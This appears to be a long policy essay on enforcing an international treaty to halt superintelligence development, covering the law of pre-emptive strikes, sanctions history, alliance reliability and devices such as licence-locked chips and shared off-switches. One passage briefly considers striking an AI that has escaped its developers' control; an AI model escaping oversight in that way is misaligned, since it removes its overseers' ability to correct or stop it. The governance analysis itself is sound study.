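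Since long before the Charter, lawyers have argued about whether a state may strike first. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later told the British that they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The British government accepted this standard and claimed to have met it. Some lawyers believe that Article 51 abolished even this narrow right, since it requires that an attack "occurs", while others think the right survived.

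Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test in 2012. He would weigh how probable the attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether the victim is likely to get another chance to prevent it. Critics object that the last factor lets a state attack long before its enemy is ready. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN Secretary-General recommended that states with good evidence of a more distant threat go to the Security Council instead of attacking.

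### States that consented and states that did not

Foreign troops do not violate Article 2(4) if the host government invites them in. An AI treaty could extend this principle by having each member consent in advance to strikes on illegal AI projects within its borders. Article XII comes close, but it authorises action against parties and non-parties in the same sentence and never states that a party consents to force on its own territory.

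Members of the African Union have accepted something similar. Its founding treaty allows the Union to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. The Union has not yet used this power to send troops against a government's will. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorised a force for Burundi and was ready to deploy it without Burundi's agreement, but Burundi refused and the Union's heads of state decided not to send it.

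The 1960 Treaty of Guarantee for Cyprus gave Britain, Greece and Turkey each a right to "take action" to restore the island's constitutional order. Turkey invoked the treaty when it invaded in 1974. Cyprus denied that the words covered military force, which the UN Charter would have forbidden anyway. The dispute suggests that an AI treaty should mention force explicitly and specify what kinds of site other members may attack.

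Even clear treaty language consenting to force may not settle the matter, because lawyers disagree about whether a government can withdraw its consent once an attack has been launched. A state that joined under threat of attack could also argue that the treaty is void, since the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids treaties obtained by an unlawful threat of force. Members would therefore weaken their legal case if they bombed one country and then invited its neighbours to sign.

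A state that has not joined the agreement cannot commit the violation that Article XII describes, because it never accepted the articles in question. A drafter could fix the wording by referring to activities that the agreement forbids its parties to undertake, but the attacker would still need a justification from outside the treaty, either self-defence or a Security Council resolution. If the United States and China agreed on a target, they would need seven more of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Russia, Britain or France. That is demanding, but a coalition strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban might well achieve it.

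### Whether a training run could count as an armed attack

The case for treating a training run as an armed attack rests on its consequences. If the legal test is the harm and not the weapon, a project likely to kill everyone would rank as the gravest kind of attack. A state that waited for a superintelligence to act might also lose any chance of defending itself. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Supporters of Article XII could argue that if the Court left that open, the law can hardly forbid a conventional strike on a building to save every state. They could add that, under Bethlehem's test, the last days of a training run may be the last opportunity to act.

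The opposing argument is that training a model is not a use of force. Training is computation done inside one country that harms nobody abroad, and the developer may intend to help humanity. Any attack would come later, from a model whose behaviour its makers did not choose. The International Court of Justice also held in the Nicaragua case that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules the state has accepted. If a government can build missiles without committing an armed attack, it is hard to see why building a model should count as one.

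The uncertainty is also much greater than with an army massing at a border. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times the compute MIRI's limit allows, and none had caused a catastrophe, so the next run just above the limit would be very unlikely to cause one. The low limit gives a sensible safety margin for inspections and approvals, but crossing it is poor evidence that an attack is imminent.

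The case for self-defence also depends on how fast the violator is moving. A violator with 10,000 H100s would still be years from the frontier when it crossed the legal limit, which would leave other states ample time to deliberate and try other means. The case is strongest against a government that has expelled its inspectors, is using a million chips and is within two weeks of a model well beyond any in existence. Even then, the attacker would be asking other states to extend the law. Most would probably judge the request by how much they themselves feared the model, and few would want a precedent that let any government bomb a foreign laboratory because of a forecast.

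If a company or a terrorist group ran the project, the attacker might invoke the doctrine that a state may strike an armed group abroad when the host state is unwilling or unable to stop the group. Several governments have relied on this doctrine, but others reject it, and its defenders still require an actual or imminent armed attack.

An AI that had escaped its developers would be a stranger target, since perhaps no state or group would have sent it. *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?*, a post on the AI and citizenship law blog Future of Citizenship, last updated on 19 October 2026, discusses the international law on using force to stop rogue AI. A host government that had lost control of a model might consent to a foreign strike, which would make the strike lawful. If it refused, the attackers would again have to show that the threat was imminent.

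Even when a state may lawfully use force, the law of armed conflict allows it to attack only military objectives, meaning objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction brings a definite military advantage. A data centre that serves an army can qualify, but one that trains a commercial model may not, however dangerous the model is. Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres have begun to test these rules, and *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four legal questions the attacks raise.

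### What earlier attacks achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, which France had built and Iraq had not yet started up. Israel claimed self-defence, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear bombs and that a later strike, on a running reactor, would spread radioactive material over the city. Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Even the United States, Israel's closest ally, voted in favour. The council imposed no sanctions, so Israel faced few consequences for the breach.

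Researchers still dispute whether the strike slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Its defenders point out that Iraq lost its most obvious source of plutonium and had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that the reactor was badly suited to making weapons material and that the attack prompted Saddam Hussein to begin a secret, better-funded effort to enrich uranium. Both may be right, since the strike could have made plutonium harder to obtain while speeding up work on uranium. Inspectors discovered and dismantled the secret programme only after Iraq's defeat in 1991. When Iraq later obstructed the inspections, the United States and Britain bombed it for four days in December 1998 in Operation Desert Fox. Scher and colleagues cite this campaign as a precedent for Protective Actions, but the inspectors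 had left before the bombing and did not return for almost four years.

Stuxnet, a computer virus reportedly built by the United States and Israel, spread through the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It varied the speed of the centrifuges until they failed, while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it broke about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials later claimed that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by 18 months to two years. Sceptics noted that Iran replaced the machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium kept growing. The virus also spread to computers around the world, which is how security researchers found it in 2010. The attack killed nobody, and Iran did not go to war over it.

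The strikes of June 2025 were far larger. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and nine days later the United States attacked three of them, dropping its heaviest conventional bombs on the buried plant at Fordow. A leaked preliminary assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The director of the CIA said Iran would need years to rebuild its main facilities, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could be enriching again within months. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA after the attacks, so inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium and outsiders knew less about the programme than they had before.

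They did not end the conflict either. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, with 900 American strikes in the first 12 hours, according to Dawn. Critics see a wider pattern of using force for purposes well beyond stopping an immediate threat. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* argues that recent American operations, including the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, are creating a new norm in practice. If so, an attack under Article XII might meet less legal resistance, but smaller countries would have more reason to fear signing a treaty that permits one.

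Some differences between AI and nuclear projects make a strike more effective, and others make it less so. Iran could make its own centrifuges, whereas few countries can make advanced chips, so a strike combined with an embargo might set back most governments for years, with China the main exception. But a finished model is much easier to save than a stock of uranium. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, which fits on a single portable drive. An attack therefore has to come before training ends, or at least before anyone copies a useful intermediate version. A government that expects an attack will make copies early, and after losing a declared data centre it may rebuild in smaller, hidden ones, much as Iraq did with its uranium programme.

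### Striking a nuclear power

Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, but the United States and China, the two states most able to build superintelligence, both do. A missile aimed at a data centre could look like the start of a larger war, especially if the building also served military command or intelligence. Leaders who feared losing their nuclear forces might use them early. The threat of conventional retaliation can also be enough to deter an attacker. In 1994 the Clinton administration drew up plans to bomb a North Korean reactor but held back, largely because North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

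Some recent cases are less alarming, and show that nuclear powers don't always respond to conventional attacks with nuclear weapons. In May 2025 India and Pakistan struck each other's air bases and stopped after four days. The following month Ukrainian drones destroyed Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, and Russia did not retaliate with a nuclear weapon. But none of these attacks aimed to take away something the target thought would decide its future, as a strike on a superintelligence project might.

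A rough calculation shows why people reach opposite conclusions about the risk. Let r be the chance that the project would kill all 8 billion people, s the share of that danger a strike would remove, e the chance that the strike starts a nuclear war, and W the number of people such a war would kill. On expected deaths alone, striking is better when:

r × s × 8 billion > e × W

Suppose a strike would remove half the danger but have a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war that kills a billion people. The expected death toll from war is 50 million, and the strike is worth the risk if r is above 1.25 percent. The decision depends mostly on r, which nobody can measure. Someone who puts it at 10 percent will want to attack, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent will consider the attack monstrous. Repeated strikes would increase the risk of war. If the members had to carry out ten such strikes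 over the decades of a halt, the chance of at least one nuclear war would be about 40 percent.

Yudkowsky accepts the risk and argues for stating the threat openly. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he imagines North Korea, with around 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips for an unmonitored data centre. He would have diplomats warn its government that the site will be destroyed with conventional weapons unless the government shuts it down. He doubts that North Korea would answer with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for it. He argues that wars have often begun because a leader failed to foresee that others would fight. He cites a view that Hitler mistook polite British warnings over Poland for weakness in 1939, and thinks a similar misunderstanding led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait. Scher and colleagues likewise expect a clear rule to deter more violations and make the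 article harder to abuse.

The argument is partly right, because a state cannot avoid crossing a line it doesn't know about. But Britain had publicly promised to support Poland five months before the invasion, so Hitler may have understood the promise and doubted that Britain would keep it. Written rules do less to remove that kind of doubt. Yudkowsky wants force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and Article XII falls short of this. Each party judges the evidence for itself and may choose whether to act, and the article does not require it to warn the target.

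His example also has the United States and China on the same side. So does *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, which describes a reckless country surrounded by an alliance of world powers that understand the danger. It argues that most governments would have little reason to defy a ban once they saw building superintelligence as suicide. The threat of force would then matter mainly for leaders who disagreed, and they would be the least likely to accept an attack as self-defence. If the United States or China broke the ban, the other would have to threaten it alone or with much weaker allies, and both would know how destructive a war could be.

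A drafter could make the rule more predictable by requiring a private warning and a deadline before any attack on a nuclear-armed state, and a promise not to strike its nuclear forces or their command systems. The state might use the time to copy its model or move its air defences, but it would also have a last chance to let inspectors in, and its generals would be less likely to mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear war.

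## Pledges of collective support and whether they are kept

A warning deters a government only if that government expects somebody to act on it. Under the MIRI draft, every sanction or strike depends on member governments keeping their pledges, perhaps many years after making them.

### The wording of three pledges

The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, demanded the firmest promise. Article 16 of *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, in the United Nations' text, automatically treats a member that goes to war in breach of its obligations as having committed an act of war against every other member. The others "undertake immediately" to end all trade and financial relations with it, and to stop the citizens of non-members from dealing with it too. They also promise to help one another bear the losses. The military commitment is weaker, because the League's Council can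 only recommend what forces each government should send.

Article 5 of NATO's *North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) treats an armed attack on one ally as an attack on all, but requires each ally to take only "such action as it deems necessary", so an ally could send troops or only supplies. American senators wanted this latitude because their constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, and Article 11 adds that the parties will carry out the treaty through their own constitutional processes. According to CEPA's *NATO's Response to Aggression*, the text also requires the allies to agree first that an armed attack took place. The wording hardly requires a vote, but the allies did decide jointly the only time they invoked the article, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They then sent surveillance aircraft to patrol American skies.

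The MIRI draft asks for less than either treaty:

| | League, Article 16 | NATO, Article 5 | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | War in breach of the Covenant | Armed attack on an ally in Europe or North America | Work on superintelligence, or an imminent intention to start |
| What members must do | End all trade and finance with the violator | Assist the victim | Assist, or "not impede", reasonable measures against non-parties |
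| What each member may choose | Whether to send forces | What kind of help to give | Whether to impose sanctions or use force |

Scher and colleagues include some firm duties in the agreement. A party must stop illegal training at home, normally refuse chips to non-parties, give no help to prohibited research anywhere, and offer asylum or similar protection to whistleblowers. It also promises not to retaliate against a measured Protective Action. Most of these duties call for restraint. The wording is weaker for tasks that would cost a government money or expose it to danger. Members are "encouraged, but not obligated" to help detect dangerous projects in non-party countries. A party "may" impose sanctions or take Protective Actions but need not, even when the Executive Council asks for them.

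The draft permits much more enforcement than it requires. Scher and colleagues still regard their Article I as stronger than the equivalent article of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the nuclear powers promise not to help other states get nuclear weapons. A party to the AI agreement must at least not obstruct those trying to stop a project.

### Whether to make enforcement a duty

Scher and colleagues explain their choice most fully for surveillance. They think an obligation to spy would be unnecessary because a foreign superintelligence project would threaten every party, which already gives each a strong reason to watch for one. A similar argument applies to penalties. Members who believe the treaty's premise will impose them without being obliged to, and an obligation may not persuade members who have stopped believing it.

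A stronger promise might also keep important states out. The United States never joined the League of Nations, largely because enough senators objected to Article 10 of the Covenant, which committed members to defend one another's territory. If punishment were automatic and the evidence against an accused state were no better than the evidence against Iraq in 2003, members would have to choose between punishing an innocent country and breaking the treaty themselves. If punishment were optional, they could decline to act, which would damage the agreement less than openly breaking a promise.

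If a treaty says only that its ten members "may" act against a violator, the violator can hope that each will wait for another to go first. A duty to act would also protect the smaller members. If South Korea stopped selling memory chips to China by choice, Beijing could treat the decision as hostile and try to negotiate a reversal. With a treaty obligation, a Korean minister could answer that she had no choice and that nine other governments were doing the same. A firm obligation, unlike an option, also gives parliaments something to write into law beforehand.

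The draft could combine the two approaches by requiring members to stop selling chips to a violator and close their markets to it once an agreed body had found a breach, while leaving the use of force optional. The League similarly made economic penalties compulsory and military ones voluntary, and its record shows that such a scheme can fail even when members agree that a breach has occurred.

### The League's sanctions on Italy

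Governments had begun to loosen Article 16 long before they used it. An early law article, *Economic Sanctions and International Security*, points out that sanctions would depend on plans that the Council considered feasible. In 1921 the League's Assembly resolved that each member should decide for itself whether a breach had taken place. It also proposed amendments, which the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)* reproduces and annotates. One would have let the Council postpone sanctions for particular members to reduce their losses. Too few governments ratified it for it to take effect, but it shows how quickly they had come to worry about the losses they might suffer by imposing sanctions "immediately", as Article 16 required.

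The League of Nations responded quickly and with unusual unity when Italy invaded Ethiopia, a fellow member, on 3 October 1935. Within days the Council found Italy in breach of the Covenant, and about 50 of the 54 members in the Assembly agreed. From 18 November most of them banned arms sales and loans to Italy, refused Italian goods, and stopped selling it rubber, tin and some other materials.

But League members kept selling Italy the oil its army depended on. Britain and France, the two strongest members, hoped for Italian help against Hitler's Germany and feared that an oil embargo would start a war in the Mediterranean. Britain also left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships. In December, the British foreign secretary and the French prime minister secretly agreed on a plan to give Italy much of Ethiopia. Newspapers published the plan, which caused a public outcry. The United States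 and Germany were outside the League, and American oil sales to Italy rose sharply.

In February 1936 a League committee estimated that an oil embargo would take about three and a half months to work if every member joined and the United States held its sales to the normal level. Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital less than three months later, and the League lifted its sanctions in July. Mussolini reportedly later told Hitler that an oil embargo would have forced him to withdraw within a week, though he may have been exaggerating to mock the League.

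The League's members had kept the part of their promise that demanded the least of them. They behaved similarly in December 1939, after the Soviet Union attacked Finland. According to U.S. State Department notes, the League Council expelled the Soviet Union two weeks after the invasion, with no votes against. Expulsion required almost nothing of the other members, and no general embargo followed.

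An AI treaty could fail in a similar way. Its members might impose visa bans on a violator within days but argue for months about restricting chips, electricity equipment or whichever export mattered most. Drafters can reduce this risk by listing the decisive goods in the treaty, so that leaving one out of the sanctions would be an obvious breach.

### Why each state would prefer others to act

Britain's reluctance to close the canal illustrates a general problem. A state that imposes a penalty loses trade or endangers its own forces, while every state benefits if the violator stops. Each government would therefore prefer that others impose the penalty, which economists call free-riding.

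Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how much a treaty can achieve when no outside body enforces it. An agreement is self-enforcing if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the FAO, gives a worked example of his model with ten identical countries that share a pollution problem. If a country cuts its own pollution by q and all ten together cut theirs by Q, its net benefit is:

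net benefit = 10Q − 0.125q²

Every country gains from the total, but each pays for its own share, and the cost rises steeply with effort. A country that thinks only of itself cuts 40 units. Members of an agreement count the benefits to one another, so three members cut 120 units each and four cut 160. The outsiders still cut 40, and the results are as follows:

| Members | Net benefit to each member | Net benefit to each outsider | Total for all ten |
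|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

When three countries have joined, a country outside the agreement earns 6,200. It would earn 5,600 as the fourth member, so it stays out, and a fourth member would leave for the same reason. A country deciding whether to become the third member earns 4,600 either way, and the example assumes that it joins. The agreement therefore stops at three of the ten countries and captures about 12 percent of what full cooperation would add, even though every country would be far better off if all ten joined.

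The members in this model punish a country that leaves by reducing their own efforts. The punishment is mild because one departure changes little when many countries are involved, and a harsher punishment would hurt the punishers too. Barrett also studied a version in which the countries meet repeatedly, and a punishment counts only if the others would not prefer to call it off and resume cooperation. This condition matters for sanctions because countries are always tempted to forgive a violation and resume trading. In both versions, a treaty can do little when many countries share the problem.

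This conclusion is less bleak for enforcing an AI treaty than for cutting pollution. Barrett's ten countries are identical, but a few states control the supply of chips, so three members may be enough if they are the United States, China and the Netherlands. The largest powers also have so much at stake that they might pay for enforcement without help from others. The MIRI draft relies on their willingness to pay, since only members of the Executive Council contribute to the coalition's regular budget.

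Smaller states have more reason to hold back. In a post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team accepts that monitoring countries outside the agreement costs money, and that this burden is heaviest early on, when there are many outsiders and few members, and is large relative to a small country's economy. Companies would also lobby their governments against joining if foreign rivals could undercut them by ignoring the rules. The team proposes that the founders bear most of the early costs, give members access to shared computing clusters, and ban imports of AI services from non-members. Such trade measures change the figures in Barrett's table much as a tariff does in Nordhaus's climate club.

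Trade restrictions can enforce a treaty only if members actually impose them. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate treaty has to enforce both participation and compliance, but that trade restrictions strong enough to do this may lack credibility. An import ban harsh enough to make a large economy join will usually hurt that economy's trading partners too.

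The MIRI Technical Governance Team describes a worse possibility than free-riding. If members learn that an outsider is racing towards superintelligence and doubt that anyone can stop it, those with their own chips may abandon the agreement and join the race. The failed pledge would then let one violator escape and also turn some enforcers into violators.

### How often allies keep their word

Political scientists have measured whether states keep their promises most carefully in the case of military alliances. In 1980 Alan Sabrosky found that when war came, allies fought alongside their partners only 27 percent of the time. Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell challenged that figure in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (2000) by reading the treaties to see what each one required and when. A promise to defend France against Germany, for example, does not apply when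 France attacks somebody else. Counting only the wars in which a promise applied, they found that states honoured about three in four commitments between 1816 and 1944.

Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), and the share of commitments that allies kept in war fell to about half. The share was 66 percent before 1945, slightly below what Leeds and her co-authors had found, partly because Berkemeier and Fuhrmann used updated lists of alliances and wars. It was only 22 percent after 1945, a period the earlier study had not covered, and this explains most of the gap between the two studies.

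The type of promise also made a large difference. States honoured 78 percent of promises to stay neutral and 74 percent of promises to join in an attack, but only 41 percent of promises to defend a partner. A duty to impose sanctions resembles a defence pact because it requires a state to accept losses in response to someone else's actions. The MIRI draft's promise not to impede is closer to neutrality, so this evidence suggests members would be more likely to keep it. That is a fair argument for the cautious wording, but a coalition whose members only stood aside would not stop anyone.

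None of these rates directly measures how reliable alliances are, because aggressors prefer to attack states whose allies look unlikely to fight. Suppose that governments have made 100 pledges, 80 firm and 20 hollow, and that aggressors can usually tell which are which. They challenge 4 of the firm pledges and 10 of the hollow ones. Historians would record that states kept 4 of 14 pledges, or 29 percent, although 80 percent of all the pledges were firm. NATO, the most successful alliance of the Cold War, adds almost nothing to the count of promises kept because the Soviet Union never attacked a member.

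This selection may explain much of the fall after 1945. Nuclear weapons made the strongest alliances too dangerous to challenge, so the alliances that were tested were weaker regional pacts. Selection also biases the record in the other direction. Cautious governments avoid promises they don't expect to keep, so the promises they do sign are kept more often than a random promise would be.

NATO's record also suggests that the wording of a pledge matters less than what members do to back it up. The League of Nations failed even though its text was stronger than NATO's. The United States backed its NATO pledge by keeping several hundred thousand troops in Western Europe for most of the Cold War. A Soviet invasion would have killed many of them in its first days, after which any president would have had little freedom to choose a token response.

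An AI treaty may have to last for decades, which makes its pledges harder to rely on. In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states were more likely to break an alliance if their power or political institutions had changed since they signed it. Advanced AI could change the balance of power much faster than industrialization did in the nineteenth century.

### Ten pledges when eight are needed

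Imagine that ten states promise to stop trading with any violator, and that the sanctions work only if at least eight of them follow through. If each keeps its word with probability p, and each decides independently, the chance of success is:

P(at least 8) = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

The three terms cover the cases in which exactly eight, nine or ten states act, and 45 is the number of ways to choose the two states that don't act when eight do.

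| Chance that each state keeps its word | Chance that at least 8 of 10 act | Chance that at least 6 of 10 act |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 93 percent | More than 99 percent |
| 75 percent | 53 percent | 92 percent |
| 50 percent | 5 percent | 38 percent |

Fairly reliable states can thus form an unreliable coalition. At 75 percent, the average that Leeds, Long and Mitchell found for alliances, the sanctions would fail almost half the time. If only six of the ten states were needed, as in the last column, the sanctions would succeed 92 percent of the time, so recruiting a few more suppliers may help more than tightening the wording of the pledge. These figures can also serve as the chance of punishment in the deterrence condition. If a violator thinks the coalition has only a 5 percent chance of holding, even a large penalty will do little to deter it.

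Real governments don't decide independently, because they watch one another, face the same recessions and depend on the same powerful allies. If all ten copied Washington, the coalition would succeed whenever Washington kept its pledge, so its chance of success would be 90, 75 or 50 percent. Compared with independent decisions, copying greatly raises a weak coalition's chance of success and slightly lowers a strong one's.

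However, the average can conceal years in which the coalition is almost certain to fail. Suppose each state has a 95 percent chance of acting in good years, which make up two thirds of the total, and a 35 percent chance in bad years, when there is a financial crisis or a quarrel between the leading members. Each state still keeps its word 75 percent of the time overall, and the coalition's chance of success over all years rises to 66 percent. But that chance is 99 percent in good years and less than 1 percent in bad ones. A violator can tell from the news when a bad year has come, and will wait for one.

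Members can try to get everyone to act together, for example through a conditional pledge under which each state must impose sanctions once seven others have committed to do so. This removes the fear of being the only country to suffer. It also weakens free-riding, because a government that knows it is the eighth can't assume that the sanctions will succeed without it. One state still has to commit first, and it will usually be one with enough at stake to take the risk.

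### Commitments that need less resolve later

States are more likely to keep a pledge if doing so doesn't require a new and courageous decision during a crisis. Drafters can try to set the response in advance through law, hardware or software.

Each member's parliament could pass a law that stops chip exports to any state found in breach unless ministers act to prevent it. The United States tried this with nuclear tests, through a 1994 law that obliged the president to cut off most aid, arms sales and government credit to any state, other than the recognised nuclear powers, that exploded a nuclear device. When India and Pakistan did so in May 1998, President Clinton imposed the sanctions within days. By July, Congress had exempted food exports to protect American wheat farmers, and in the autumn it let the president waive other penalties. Most of the remaining sanctions ended in September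 2001, when the United States wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

The law made the penalties start quickly but could not make them last. It also failed to deter the tests, although both governments knew of it. Officials can also avoid an automatic penalty by refusing to find a breach. From 1985, American aid to Pakistan required the president to certify each year that the country had no nuclear device. Presidents kept certifying this until 1990, despite growing evidence of a weapons programme, while they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. An AI law would work better if inspectors decided whether a breach had occurred, rather than the minister who would have to deal with the consequences.

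**Chips that several states must license.** A chip could be built to run only while it holds a digital licence that expires every month and that several states must sign to renew. If any one of them withheld its signature, the chips would stop working when the licence expired, without anyone having to order a shutdown or send warships or customs officers. Coalitions usually fail because their members do not act, but under this arrangement inaction would enforce the treaty.

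How many refusals should be enough is a difficult choice. Suppose that five states hold signing keys. The table shows the chance that they stop a real violator, and the chance that they stop an innocent state in a given year if each has a 5 percent chance of abusing its key in some unrelated quarrel:

| Refusals needed | Violator stopped, if each state keeps its word half the time | Violator stopped, at 75 percent | Innocent state stopped |
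|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97 percent | More than 99 percent | 23 percent |
| 2 of 5 | 81 percent | 98 percent | 2 percent |
| 3 of 5 | 50 percent | 90 percent | 0.1 percent |

With these invented numbers, requiring two refusals looks like a reasonable compromise. Even if states keep their word only half the time, it does far better than the ten-state embargo. The arithmetic assumes that the lock holds. That may be the weak point, because a violator has the chips in its own buildings and can pay engineers to defeat the lock. Chips sold before the scheme began would have no lock, and Scher and colleagues note that owners could decline to install a software update that adds one.

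Two rivals could each hold an off-switch for the other's machines, as in MSADS. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, hopes for such a system but plans for a world in which nobody has built one. In that world, great powers would have few material reasons to comply with an agreement and would do so mainly to protect their reputations. That motive depends on how much a state with advanced AI would still gain from trading with states that lack it, which Finke considers uncertain.

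Shared keys would make the threat less dependent on reputation, but each side would still have to be willing to use its key. If the United States shut down China's data centres, China would presumably shut down America's in return, and hospitals and banks in both countries would suffer. That prospect discourages both sides from abusing their keys and also from using them against a real but moderate violation, so the keys would suit a last resort better than everyday enforcement. A schedule that let each side switch off a tenth of the other's chips at first would give them a milder option.

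A state could place its largest computing clusters in data centres in a third country, which could cut the electricity if the state broke the treaty. The 2015 nuclear agreement, under which Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, is a loose precedent. If Iran had decided to build a bomb the following month, the other parties would not have needed anyone's consent to keep that material from it. The measure only provided a delay, because Iran built up a new stock after the United States left the agreement in 2018.

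Hosting works only if the host is willing to offend the owner. Switzerland or Singapore might hesitate to cut off American machines, for the same reasons that allies hesitate to impose sanctions on the United States. The owner might also copy its model elsewhere before the host cut the power. Hosting therefore seems most useful for middle-sized states, which could use it to show that they had no secret programme, and least useful for the two leading powers, which would regard dependence on a small host as a military weakness.

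**AI agents that follow treaties.** Governments may soon use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, for much of their administrative and military work. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build these agents to follow instructions unless that would breach a chosen treaty. For instance, an AI customs agent would refuse to process an export of chips to an embargoed country, even if a minister ordered it to. The article calls this a self-executing commitment and suggests that it could let states trust one another with less intrusive monitoring. The same approach could in principle extend to other promises, including mutual defence.

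Its designers build on AI companies' existing practice of training models to follow written principles. Scale AI has already marketed a military model trained on material that includes the laws of war. The designers acknowledge that much remains unsettled, such as how an agent should interpret an ambiguous treaty and whether a state is legally responsible for what its agent does. They argue for treating the agent's acts as those of the state that deploys it, so that a government could not blame its software for a breach.

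The proposal has a more basic difficulty when the treaty concerns superintelligence. Scher and colleagues maintain that nobody can be certain how a model will act in situations unlike its training. Members would therefore be relying on their ability to predict AI behaviour, when they signed the treaty because they lacked that ability. A government could also show inspectors its treaty-following agents and run others in secret, or have people do the forbidden task. The idea seems more promising for routine duties like export licensing, where other states can compare the results with trade records, than for deciding to shut down a rival's data centre.

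### A coalition of middle powers

Most of these devices need the cooperation of the United States and China, which make them and may not want them. In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues ask what other countries could promise one another without that cooperation. They argue that a middle power has little to hope for from a race to superintelligence. It can't win, and if a superpower wins and can control what it has built, the middle power will have to trust that superpower to respect its independence.

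The members would accept limits and inspections much like those in the MIRI draft, and then use their combined economies to push others to accept them. They would promise each other to:

- refuse to sell AI hardware and software to outsiders, and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services
- impose penalties that grow as a country's AI research crosses agreed lines, from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation
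- recognise the most dangerous AI development as equivalent to an armed attack, so that members could claim a right of self-defence in extreme cases.

Amadori and colleagues want signatories to impose penalties automatically and all at once, so that a target knows the consequences of each step in advance and its retaliation falls on the whole group instead of the boldest member. Nothing would take effect until the signatories accounted for at least 20 percent of both the world's economy and its population. Until then, a government could sign without provoking a superpower or losing any trade. The European Union and India would just about meet both conditions by themselves, and the EU is home to ASML, which makes the machines needed to produce advanced chips.

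This pledge is much firmer than MIRI's, and it addresses several of the problems that made the League's sanctions fail. The treaty would set the penalties in advance, and its entry condition works like a large-scale conditional pledge. Countries would lose more by staying outside as the group grew, and Amadori and colleagues hope that one superpower would eventually join to put pressure on the other.

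But the entry condition protects the members only until the treaty starts. After that, each member would again be tempted to break its pledge, and the superpowers could add to the temptation. The United States could offer India an exemption from American export controls, or remind Poland that it depends on American protection, and two or three such bargains might break the coalition. The members would also be threatening countries that could do them more harm than they could do in return, and most lawyers would dispute their claim to be acting in self-defence. Amadori and colleagues think economic pressure might succeed if the coalition formed early, but they concede that even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed superintelligence was within reach.

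## Sovereignty objections and the terms of leaving

A coalition strong enough to pressure a superpower would also have considerable power over its own members and over small countries that stayed out. Governments usually express their unease about this as a concern for sovereignty, a state's authority to run its own affairs. The word covers several complaints, and an answer to one may not address another. For example, a clause that reassures a parliament worried about foreign inspectors does nothing for a country that never signed.

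### Giving up self-government

A state that joins an AI treaty gives up a choice its people may later want back. If American voters came to think the danger was exaggerated, their government would still have to stop American companies from training large models, and nobody they elected could lift the limit alone. This objection is stronger for AI than for most subjects because opinions about its risks and benefits change quickly. Finke therefore expects governments to prefer an agreement with a plausible way to leave, and thinks they are more likely to break one that leaves them too little sovereignty.

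The classic reply to the sovereignty objection comes from a 1923 ruling by the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice. In 1921, Germany had refused to let the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company, carry munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. Germany argued that it was neutral in the war between Poland and Soviet Russia and could not help either side. But the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to the ships of every nation at peace with Germany. The court ruled against Germany by nine votes to three and ordered it to pay damages. The judges agreed that a treaty restricts how a state may use its sovereign rights, but they refused to call this an abandonment of sovereignty, because "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that could not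 bind itself would have less power, since no other state could rely on its promises.

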